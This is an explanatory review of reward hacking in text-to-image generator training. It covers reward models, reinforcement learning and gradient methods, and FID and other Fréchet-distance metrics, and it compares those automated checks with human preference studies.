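# Human preference studies and automated metrics as tests for reward hacking in image generation

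## How image generators are trained on scores, and what reward hacking means

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train a neural network on a very large collection of captioned images until it can produce new images of the same general kind. The result is called the base model. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to raise a score, which is most often a second network's estimate of how well people would like each picture.

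Any such score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people want from an image, and every proxy is sometimes wrong. Training can raise the score by producing better images or by producing images whose scores are too high. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting its errors while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. To detect it, researchers compare the generated images with real ones, score them with other networks, or ask people to choose between images the model made before and after the training.

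### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models, and both work by removing noise. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, which begins with pure random noise. The network, which also receives the prompt, estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this for a set number of steps (50 in the paper's experiments) until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The network learns to estimate noise from real images with captions. A program adds a known amount of noise to an image, the network estimates the added noise, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

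Training an image generator to fit its training images doesn't take into account whether people like the results. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that making the training images more probable under the model often makes its output look worse. This is why researchers are interested in training on a score that is closer to what people want.

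### Three routes to a higher score

The most direct way to train an image generator on a score is to follow the gradient of the reward. A reward model is a neural network, trained on human choices, that assigns a single number to an image, usually together with its prompt. Because it is a network, a computer can calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the score, trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights, and adjust the weights to raise the score. Human preferences themselves have no derivative, as the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes, so this method uses the reward model as a substitute.

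Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, introduced an early version called ReFL. It denoises up to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40 out of 40, jumps from there to an estimate of the finished picture, scores the estimate and updates the generator. The step is late because every estimate before about step 15 scored low, and the scores didn't separate good images from bad ones until after step 30. Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, instead scores the finished picture and sends the gradient back through all the steps or only the last few. Xu and colleagues had found that training on the last step alone was unstable, but Clark and colleagues got their best result from a variant of that approach.

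Training a generator on a score can raise that score sharply. HPSv2 is a reward model built from people's choices between pairs of images. Training with DRaFT raised the HPSv2 score of the open generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.2695 to 0.3536. The best of the seven other generators in the same comparison scored 0.2786, so training raised the score about nine times as much as switching to that generator would have. The score alone can't show whether the images improved enormously or whether it no longer meant what it had meant for ordinary generators.

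Reinforcement learning needs only the reward's value, not its gradient, so the reward can be anything a computer can calculate, such as the image's file size or how closely a vision-language model's description of the picture matches the prompt. Black and colleagues treat each denoising step as a decision in a sequence, with a single reward for the finished picture. Their algorithm, DDPO, generates a batch of 256 images, scores them, and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. This is slower than training with gradients, which Clark and colleagues used to raise an aesthetics predictor's score more than 200 times faster.

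*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to flow-matching models. These models normally follow a fixed path from noise to image, so the method adds randomness at each step to produce varied images for comparison. For each prompt, it generates a group of images and grades each one by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become grades of roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 become the same grades, so a trivial difference in reward can affect the generator's training as much as a large one. The method also subtracts a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's behaviour moves away from that of the base model. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, training raised the SD3.5-M generator's score from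 63% to 95%.

The simplest way to use a score leaves the generator unchanged and generates n pictures from n starting noises, keeping the one with the highest score. Clark and colleagues used the best of 16 as a baseline, and Xu and colleagues picked the top image out of 64. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) treats the procedure as a search over starting noises, in which more computing per picture yields higher scores. The scorer is now often a large multimodal language model. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026), Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues built a lighter scorer that cut the time for generating and scoring by 63.3%. Selection becomes post-training when someone trains the generator on the selected images. Black and colleagues also tried this, fine-tuning only on samples with rewards above a threshold, and found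 it weaker than DDPO.

### The checks, and the formula behind pairwise choice

Reference-based metrics compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart the two sets are in the features of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network. Lower scores are better. FID applies to the set as a whole and can't be used to judge a single image.

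Researchers can use a reward model to test an image generator as well as to train one. The test is useful only if the generator was not trained on that reward model, in which case the result is called a held-out score.

In a pairwise user study, people see two images generated from the same prompt, typically one from the base model and one from the post-trained model, and choose the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people choose its image.

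Many reward models and user studies rest on the same piece of arithmetic, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns choices between pairs into one strength score per image, or per generator. If image A has strength a and image B has strength b, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A has a strength of 1.5 and B has a strength of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal strengths give 50%. The formula uses only the difference, so adding 10 to every strength would not change any prediction. It can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a 73% win rate that the winning generator's strength is one unit higher.

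Xu and colleagues used this form to train their reward model, ImageReward. Annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs, and training adjusted the network's scores to make the annotators' choices more probable. If the network gave a 73% chance to the image the annotator preferred, the loss for that pair would be −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator preferred the other image, the loss would be about 1.31.

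### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

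For image generation, a policy is a generator with a particular set of weights, and J is its average score over prompts and starting noises. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0. The owner values those results at 1 and 2, so the reward reverses the owner's ranking. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, the reward doesn't reverse the ranking of any two results.

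Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may include any amount of randomness, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Practically every image score is therefore hackable. This is a useful warning, but it does not show whether a given generator has hacked its reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, criticise the earlier condition on these grounds and define hacking relative to a base policy. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on what the base policy does. Hacking has happened if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. An experimenter can test for this by comparing the post-trained generator with the base model. The test does not count a generator as hacking if it improves, then loses half of the improvement while its score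 keeps climbing, because it still ends above its starting point. This is over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a rising proxy still brings better images.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" to mean that scores rise while people judge the images to be worse. Clark and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also count a loss of variety, where the generator produces nearly the same high-scoring picture from every starting noise. Each of those pictures may be fine by itself, so a study that shows people one pair at a time can easily miss the problem.

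A rising score may also reflect real improvement. In Clark and colleagues' tests, baseline Stable Diffusion produced a faithful picture of "a raccoon washing dishes" less than half the time, and the post-trained model almost always did. An apparent fall in human preference, meanwhile, may be measurement noise. A win rate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of five percentage points, so 46% for the post-trained model is weak evidence that people prefer the baseline. People also judge inconsistently, and Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on only about 65% of pairs. Collecting more votes averages out this noise, but scoring more images does not reduce a systematic error in the proxy.

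Changes of style are harder to classify as reward hacking. When Black and colleagues trained on prompts about animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes, nearly all the images drifted towards unrequested cartoons. They guess that such scenes may mostly appear as illustrations in the original training data, or that the vision-language model used to compute the reward may recognise simple cartoons more easily. The drift is a welcome change of style if people prefer the cartoons, but if they wanted photographs, the reward has favoured images that are easy for a machine to recognise. The classification can also depend on the prompt. Clark and colleagues' model sometimes produced ornate pictures when the prompt called for a simple drawing, though the same detail would have suited other prompts.

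Other cases are clear examples of reward hacking. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for images that are hard to compress, and it learned to produce high-frequency noise. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that generators trained on GenEval alone simplify the composition and leave out the background, which GenEval's object detector does not check for.

### What selection does when the score has errors

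Choosing images by a proxy score creates a gap between score and quality even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that proxy = quality + error, and that across the base model's images quality and error are independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if we draw 16 images and keep the one with the highest proxy, its proxy will average about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that on average. The chosen image is therefore about 1.25 units better than average, and its proxy overstates its quality by about 1.25 units.

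Choosing by the proxy improves quality, but only by half as much as the proxy score suggests. With 1,000 images to choose from instead of 16, the winner has a proxy score of about 4.6 and a quality of about 2.3. As long as errors are independent of quality, the winner's average quality never drops below the base model's, even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. This is because among images with the same error, a higher proxy score means higher quality, so choosing by the proxy favours the better images at every level of error.

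For that to happen, the proxy's error has to be large where quality is low, and the optimisation has to be able to reach those images. Suppose the proxy in the example also has a flaw that gives one image in 1,000 a score of 8 when its quality is −3. Across the base model's images, this barely lowers the correlation between proxy and quality, from 0.71 to 0.68. A draw of 16 includes a flawed image less than 2% of the time, and the selected image's average quality is still about 1.2. A draw of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and it is almost always selected, so average quality falls to about −1. The proxy is good by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard, but selecting from 1,000 images gives worse results on average than no selection.

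Training does not depend on chance alone to produce flawed images that score well. Once one has appeared, reinforcement learning makes similar images more common in the next batch, and a gradient can push the generator towards such images before any has appeared. In one of Black and colleagues' experiments, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals and a vision-language model supplied the reward. The generator began to write the number into the picture. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, which a base model would almost never produce by chance. Selection without training raises the same concern. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that searching for high scores may turn up images that work as attacks on the scorer.

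Some experimental evidence supports the idea that reward hacking comes from scoring errors that training can find. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on the preference score HPS v2.1 often raised that score while other scores and visible quality fell. The problem lessened when the reward was flattened so that small changes to the image or to network weights no longer caused sharp jumps in the score.

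A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the base model, should also help, because the proxy works there. It helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where training on GenEval reached 95% with or without the penalty, but DeQA, a separate image-quality score, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. *Explicit Critic Guidance*, however, compared runs at similar reward values and found similar hacking with and without the penalty, which would mean that the penalty mostly slows hacking down. The results conflict on the comparison that matters, quality at equal reward. The training methods differ, so the penalty may prevent hacking in some set-ups and only delay it in others.

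### What a check has to satisfy

The winning image in the best-of-16 example could also be rated by a second, equally accurate scorer. If the two scorers' errors are independent, the second score rises by 1.25, exactly the gain in quality. If their errors correlate at 0.6, it rises by 2.0. If their errors are identical, it rises by the full 2.5, and the check reveals none of the first scorer's error. A check therefore needs errors that differ from those of the score that training raised. It must also track quality, because even random scores have independent errors.

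Reward models often fail as independent checks on one another. Clark and colleagues note that HPSv2 and PickScore, another reward model trained on people's choices, both start from the same network, OpenCLIP-H, although their human choices came from different sources. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, their quality metrics showed no decline even though the images had converged on a single style. They attributed this to probable overlap between PickScore and those metrics. Ba and colleagues trained a generator only to raise its CLIP score, a measure of how well image and prompt match. After 400 steps, that score had risen 7.3% and a related alignment score had risen 6.2%, but two human preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Checking only the alignment score would have missed that decline.

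Adding more scores does not guarantee that their errors will differ. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had malformed objects. Eight existing scores rated the image without malformed objects higher with accuracies between 0.39 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. A generator could therefore do well on most of these scores while producing many images with duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

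Human judges are more independent of a reward model than another reward model is, but they are not fully independent, because the reward model learned from people's choices. Whatever misled the annotators who made those choices may also mislead participants in a user study.

A check also loses its independence when developers start training on it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes extra rewards aimed at known exploits, such as the garbled, unrequested text that some reward models encourage. Some of these rewards judge a single picture, and others compare it with what the frozen base model made from the same prompt. They may well remove the faults they target, but the training has then optimised for good results on them, so evidence about the pictures has to come from checks that were not used in training.

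## Experiments that optimise FID directly

Researchers often report FID for a generator trained on some other score, reasoning that a generator can't have exploited a metric it never trained on. The strength of this evidence depends on how far FID can fall without the images getting better. Several groups have measured this by optimising FID directly.

### The formula and what it leaves out

To compute FID, a program passes both sets of images, real and generated, through Inception-v3, which learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. Just before its final classification step, the network reduces each image to 2,048 numbers, the image's features. For each set, the program calculates the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features. With μ_r and Σ_r for the real images and μ_g and Σ_g for the generated ones,

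FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. It grows if, for example, the generated images have more of some texture on average than the real ones. In the second term, Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the exponent ½ is a matrix square root. This term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal, and it grows when the features' variances or correlations differ between the two sets. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.8 in the real images and 0 in the generated ones. The first term is then zero and the second is about 0.42.

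With only one feature, the formula shrinks to

(difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)²

If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real images, and mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.8 in the generated ones, the distance is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

Suppose the feature follows a standard normal distribution in the real images, but is −1 in half of the generated images and +1 in the other half. The generated values also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the distance is zero, which is a perfect score. If the feature were brightness, most real photographs would have medium brightness, while every generated picture would be distinctly dark or bright.

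This happens because the formula replaces each set of features with a bell curve that has the same mean and covariance. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) calls FID a "computationally convenient Gaussian proxy" for a fuller measure, the Wasserstein distance. That distance depends on how far values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and its square is about 0.40 for the −1/+1 example. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that averages such distances along many random directions in feature space. It also extends the counterexample to any number of features, using two points for each direction in which the features vary. A set of at most 4,096 distinct feature vectors, repeated in the right proportions, could therefore match the mean and covariance of the Inception features of all of ImageNet.

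There may be no picture that produces a given feature vector. Chen (2026) tested this in *What FID Hides* by starting from 512 small images of pure noise and adjusting their pixels until the mean and covariance of their features approached those of a reference set of photographs. The results still look like noise. Their FID is 24.7, while 512 real photographs outside the reference set score 58.6. Both figures are high because 512 images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries. The comparison also favours the noise, because Chen fitted it to the same statistics that FID compares. The experiment shows that noise can get a better FID than a small sample of photographs, but not that it can do so against 50,000 photographs.

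Chen also built artificial features that fall into two clusters but share the mean and covariance of features from real images. Their FID scores were almost the same as those of real features, even with larger samples. With 2,000 samples, the artificial features scored 24.5 and the real ones 24.3. With 25,000 samples, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99.

### Choosing images to match ImageNet classes

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that lowered FID without altering any pixels. The researchers suspected that FID depends heavily on which ImageNet classes the images resemble, because Inception's features are only one linear step away from its class scores. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. When they mapped which parts of generated portraits influenced FID most, regions such as seat belts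 and bow ties stood out more than the faces.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how many of the real images Inception assigned to each class, then selected generated images in the same proportions. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. In a stronger version of the experiment, they generated 250,000 candidate images, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise FID. Drawing 50,000 images according to those weights lowered the FID of generated portraits from 5.30 to 1.78, and the reductions across the five datasets ranged from 42% to 72%. They remark that a 60% improvement would normally count as a major breakthrough and be obvious to anyone looking at the pictures. In this experiment the generator had not changed, and portraits with high weights had visible faults about as often as portraits with low weights.

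The researchers also computed the Fréchet distance for the same selections with other feature extractors. With CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, the distance fell by only 4% to 11%. With ResNet-50, which, like Inception, learned ImageNet's classes, it fell by 17% to 42%. A check against ResNet-50 alone would therefore have seemed to confirm the FID result.

This kind of error can also happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues give the example of Projected FastGAN, which was trained with help from an ImageNet classifier. It matched the FID of an older generator, StyleGAN2, although people rated its faces worse. They advise confirming any gain in FID with a feature extractor that was not trained on ImageNet. They still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run, but they wrote this before large-scale training on FID itself.

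### Training on the Fréchet distance

Until recently, FID was practical only as a test, because a stable estimate takes tens of thousands of images and the obvious way to train on it would require backpropagating through all of them at every step. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) avoid this by estimating the distance from many images but backpropagating through only a few at each step.

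FD-loss keeps the features of recently generated images, for example the last 50,000, in a queue. At each step the generator makes 1,024 new images, whose features replace the oldest ones in the queue. The method then calculates the Fréchet distance between the queue and the real images, whose mean and covariance are stored in advance. Gradients flow only through the new images, and the older features count as constants. So if the recent images have been too bright on average, the gradient makes the new ones darker. A second version replaces the queue with running averages, in which each new batch has a weight of 0.1%.

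The base model in the main tests was pMF-B, a small generator that makes a picture in one step from an ImageNet class label instead of a written prompt. Its FID was 3.31. Training on the distance computed from each batch alone worsened it to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 lowered FID to 0.89, and running averages lowered it to 0.81. Larger generators and longer training gave the best result, 0.72. For comparison, 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set, have an FID of 1.68.

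The generated pictures are therefore closer to the training photographs, as measured by FID, than other real photographs are. This alone does not prove reward hacking, because FID measures distance from the training set's statistics, and a generator that reproduced the training set exactly would score zero. But Yang and colleagues point out that many recent generators score below 1.68, while people can still clearly tell their pictures from photographs.

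To see what FID was missing, Yang and colleagues repeated the training with other feature extractors and tested each resulting generator with every extractor. Raw distances aren't comparable between extractors, so they divided each one by the distance for the validation photographs. Real photographs therefore score 1, and lower is better. FDr6 is the average of this ratio over six extractors. Besides Inception and CLIP, the six are ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network like Inception; DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images without labels; and SigLIP2, which learned from images with captions.

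| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
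| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Apart from real photographs, the generator trained on a given extractor has the lowest ratio in that extractor's column. None of the generators trained on CLIP, and the lowest ratio in that column belongs to the one trained on three extractors together. Training on Inception lowered the ratio in every column, but it cut the Inception ratio by 76% and the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Most of the gain in FID did not carry over, so the training seems to have produced real improvement along with a good deal of specialisation.

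Training on SigLIP2 instead raised FID from 3.31 to 7.71, while the CLIP ratio fell by more than half. By FID alone, this training would seem to have damaged the generator. Yang and colleagues judge that the generators trained on newer extractors draw better-structured objects than the one with the lowest FID, but this is their own reading of sample pictures.

FDr6 is a better check than FID alone, but it is an unweighted average of ratios of very different sizes. For the base model, SigLIP2 and CLIP account for about two-thirds of it and Inception for about 2%, so a generator can greatly improve its FDr6 by improving on SigLIP2 and CLIP. FDr6 is also not a held-out score for the generator in the last row, which trained on three of the six extractors. On the other three (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP), that generator's average ratio fell from about 11.8 to 5.1, a reduction of 57% compared with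 69% for FDr6. Yang and colleagues say that FDr6 should not replace human evaluation.

In some runs, training on Inception made FDr6 worse. JiT generators normally build an image in 50 steps, and Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to make them do it in one. Training on Inception alone lowered the smallest JiT's FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised its FDr6 from 15.65 to 22.48. The two larger versions also improved on FID and got worse on FDr6. The comparison is not quite fair, because the base model used 50 steps and the trained one used one. But one-step generators of the same size trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together reached an FDr6 of 5.53, so one step was enough for a much better result.

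Yang and colleagues also tested how misleading they could make Inception-based scores. They raised pMF-B's learning rate a hundredfold and also trained it on the Inception Score, an older metric that is high when Inception classifies each image confidently and the set covers many classes. The resulting generator had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, still better than the base model's. Its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and its FDr6 was 50.66. Anyone could spot this reward hacking by looking at the pictures, even though both of the field's traditional scores improved.

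### What people chose

Yang and colleagues ran a pairwise user study in case FDr6 was a "broader but still hackable automatic metric". Each trial showed two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class, and the voter picked the grid with the higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. The researchers hid which model had made each grid and randomised the grids' left-right order. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes.

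Voters preferred the post-trained generators to their base models in all three generator families tested. The post-trained generators had all trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, so the votes are evidence that training on several feature spaces improves pictures. They don't show whether people would prefer a generator trained on Inception alone to its base model. That comparison would have been more useful for judging FID, because FID and FDr6 sometimes disagree on it.

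The study also compared generators with real photographs, which is a more direct test of FID. The most successful generator, the largest pMF, had a better FID than the photographs (0.77 against 1.68), but voters chose the photographs more often. FDr6 agreed with the voters, at 1.89 for the generator and 1.00 for the photographs. This is only one comparison, and each voter cast about 170 votes, so a few people's habits could have affected the result. Still, a score that ranks generated pictures above photographs seems unlikely to measure realism in this range.

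### Visible noise that lowers FID

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term Fréchet hacking for cases where the distance used in training keeps improving while the pictures, or the distances in other feature spaces, stall or get worse. In their simplest demonstration, they froze the generator, pMF-B, and learned a single noise pattern to add to all of its pictures, optimising it only to lower FID. The noise added clearly visible fine-grained artefacts, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. Replacing pMF-B with the next larger pMF, which has about three and a half times as many weights, lowers FID only to 2.72.

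The same thing can happen gradually in training. Gao and colleagues trained the smallest JiT on Inception alone. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. These figures cover only a late part of the run, so they suggest over-optimisation but don't necessarily mean that the generator ended up worse than it started. This interpretation also assumes that CLIP is the better guide, which Gao and colleagues support with sample pictures that show artefacts, but not with a user study.

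### An extractor that trains against the generator

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to the extractors being fixed. If a fault in the images barely affects an extractor's features, that remains true throughout training, so training does little to correct it. Their remedy, AdvFD, adds another extractor, which starts as a copy of Inception and trains alongside the generator. Some training steps update the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in all the feature spaces. Others hold the generator fixed and update the new extractor to increase the distance in its own feature space, so that it picks up features on which real and generated images still differ.

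An extractor could increase the Fréchet distance without finding anything new, just by scaling up its features. Doubling every feature quadruples the distance. To prevent this, AdvFD rescales the features so that those of real images always have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. This step, called whitening, was essential. Without it, the smallest JiT ended with an FID of 10.69 and an FDr6 of 58.50.

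With whitening, AdvFD did better than FD-loss. Both methods trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE, so Gao and colleagues used the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP as a held-out score. This score fell from 8.45 with FD-loss to 6.03 with AdvFD for the smallest JiT, and by 41% and 34% for the two larger versions. It fell by only about 6% and 7% for the larger pMF generators.

The generator can still exploit the new extractor as it stands at any moment, but the extractor then changes by design. If the generator had only found a new way to score well, its scores should improve much more on the trained extractors than on the held-out ones. For the smallest JiT, the published averages imply that the ratios fell by about 31% on the trained extractors and 29% on the held-out ones, which looks like general improvement.

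Two other controls run by Gao and colleagues are a poor comparison for judging whether AdvFD prevents reward hacking. Both used the smallest JiT. One trained for longer with plain FD-loss, and the other added the extra extractor but kept it frozen. Both did worse than ordinary FD-loss, with held-out scores of 8.63 and 8.71, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from letting the extractor adapt. But the controls also got much worse on the three extractors they were training on, where the average ratio rose from about 2.6 to 6.8 with longer training and to about 13 with the frozen extractor. In reward hacking the trained score improves, so something else went wrong in these runs, perhaps instability or a conflict between the extractors.

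Gao and colleagues compared several weights for the adversarial term, and the one they used for JiT had the best held-out score, so that score was not completely held out. This probably inflated the result only a little, since there were few settings to choose from. The lack of human votes on the images is a larger gap. ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP are all fixed networks, and a fault that affects none of their features would not show up in the held-out score, however the generator was trained.

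### A check that is not another distance

Medical imaging allows a different kind of test, because synthetic scans can be judged by how useful they are for a practical task. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained generators of liver scans with FD-loss. They used the synthetic scans as extra training data for networks that outline tumours, then tested those networks on real patients' scans using the Dice score, which is 100% when the predicted outline matches the true one exactly.

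On one set of liver scans, synthetic data from the generator before FD-loss gave a tumour score of 46.9%. The score fell to 44.5% after FD-loss with Inception features, but rose to 52.3% with features from MedDINOv3, a network trained on abdominal scans. On a second set, it fell from 60.9% to 55.8% with Inception and rose to 64.5% with MedDINOv3. Training on Inception features therefore seems to have made the synthetic scans less useful, although Marshall and colleagues mark the MedDINOv3 gains as statistically significant but not the Inception losses. Using an extractor trained on medical images did not always help, as a version of Inception trained on CT, MRI and ultrasound images gave the worst result on the second set, 52.4%.

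Usefulness for outlining tumours is a narrower standard than human preference, and liver scans are unusually different from the photographs Inception was trained on. But this check does not depend on the mean and covariance of any extractor's features, so it could have contradicted the Fréchet distances. Instead, both showed that the effect of FD-loss depends heavily on the choice of extractor.

### What disagreement between extractors detects

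When the distance falls on the extractor used in training but rises on another, the generator has probably specialised in the first extractor's features. This is the kind of reward hacking that comparing extractors detects best. The noise pattern, the reweighted portraits and the late part of the JiT run all involve changes that suit Inception in particular. A smaller gain on the second extractor is a weaker sign of specialisation, and some difference is expected even from a real improvement because extractors differ in sensitivity.

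When extractors give conflicting results about whether a generator has improved, the FID scores don't show which extractor is right. Training a generator on SigLIP2 FID worsened its Inception FID and improved its CLIP FID, while training on Inception FID sometimes did the reverse. Yang and colleagues favour the newer extractors because of how the images look, so their choice rests on human judgement.

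The result can also depend on which second extractor a researcher picks. When Yang and colleagues trained the largest JiT on Inception, the MAE ratio more than doubled, from 5.65 to 13.21, and the SigLIP2 ratio rose from 11.91 to 20.70. But the CLIP ratio fell slightly, from 20.40 to 19.44, and the ConvNeXt ratio fell by about a quarter. A researcher who checked only CLIP, as the 2022 advice would have allowed, would have found nothing wrong. This is a good reason to use several extractors and look at each ratio separately, since an average can hide a ratio that got worse.

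Some failures would go undetected even if all six extractors agreed, because every Fréchet distance compares whole sets of images using only means and covariances. For example, a generator could draw perfect dogs when asked for cats and perfect cats when asked for dogs. With equal numbers of both prompts, its set of images would be the same as a correct generator's, and so would all six distances. A generator that copied its training photographs would also score almost perfectly.

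All six distances can also rise when the pictures have not become worse, because they measure how closely the pictures resemble the reference set. Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to train SD3.5 Medium, a text-to-image generator, on two sets of reference images. Its pictures tended towards photographic realism when the reference was three million images from the web, and they took on the style of 60,000 stylised GPT-4o images when those were the reference. If training on human preferences moves a generator towards a style that people prefer to photographs, its distance from a set of photographs may well increase on every extractor, just as it would if the pictures had become worse.

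## Comparisons of FID rankings with human judgements

Most generators are not trained on FID. Researchers compute it after training to rank models, so its value as a check also depends on whether it ranks them as people would when nobody has tried to exploit it. Since 2019, several groups have tested this by collecting human judgements of images from the same models.

Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2024 and used generators that are now obsolete, so they are mainly useful for understanding how researchers lost confidence in FID. In some, people judged whether a picture was real, and in others they chose the best of several pictures. The first task is the fairer test of FID because FID measures distance from real images.

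### Is this picture real?

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced two versions of a task in which people judge whether pictures are real or generated. In the timed version, the first picture appears for half a second, followed by patterns of visual noise that wipe out any afterimage. Each correct answer shortens the next exposure by 30 milliseconds, and each mistake lengthens it by 10. The exposure settles near the shortest time at which the viewer still gets about 75% of answers right, and a longer time means the generated pictures are more convincing. The untimed version shows 50 real and 50 generated pictures and measures the share of wrong answers, so 50% means people are guessing. Both versions ranked the face generators in the same order, but the untimed one took each person ten minutes instead of an hour.

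The rank correlation between FID and these human scores was −0.029. Perfect agreement would be −1, because a good generator has a low FID and its images often fool people. But the correlation is based on only six results, four from generators of small celebrity portraits and two from StyleGAN on larger portraits. On the small portraits, StyleGAN's images fooled people about half the time, the best result of the six, but its FID of 131.7 was by far the worst. Without that result, the correlation would be −0.8, which is fairly close agreement.

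Zhou and colleagues also tested generators of objects, and found a correlation of −0.282 between FID and human judgements on five ImageNet classes. For four generators on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, they report a correlation of 0.600, which would mean that FID ranked the generators in largely the opposite order to people. But the scores in their table give −0.8, so they seem to have swapped FID's correlation with another metric's.

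The two StyleGAN results on the larger portraits make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the truncation trick, which pulls the generator's random input towards its average and makes the faces more typical and less varied. Truncation raised the share of wrong answers from 19.0% to 27.6% and worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Both results may be correct, because judging one face at a time doesn't reveal a loss of variety.

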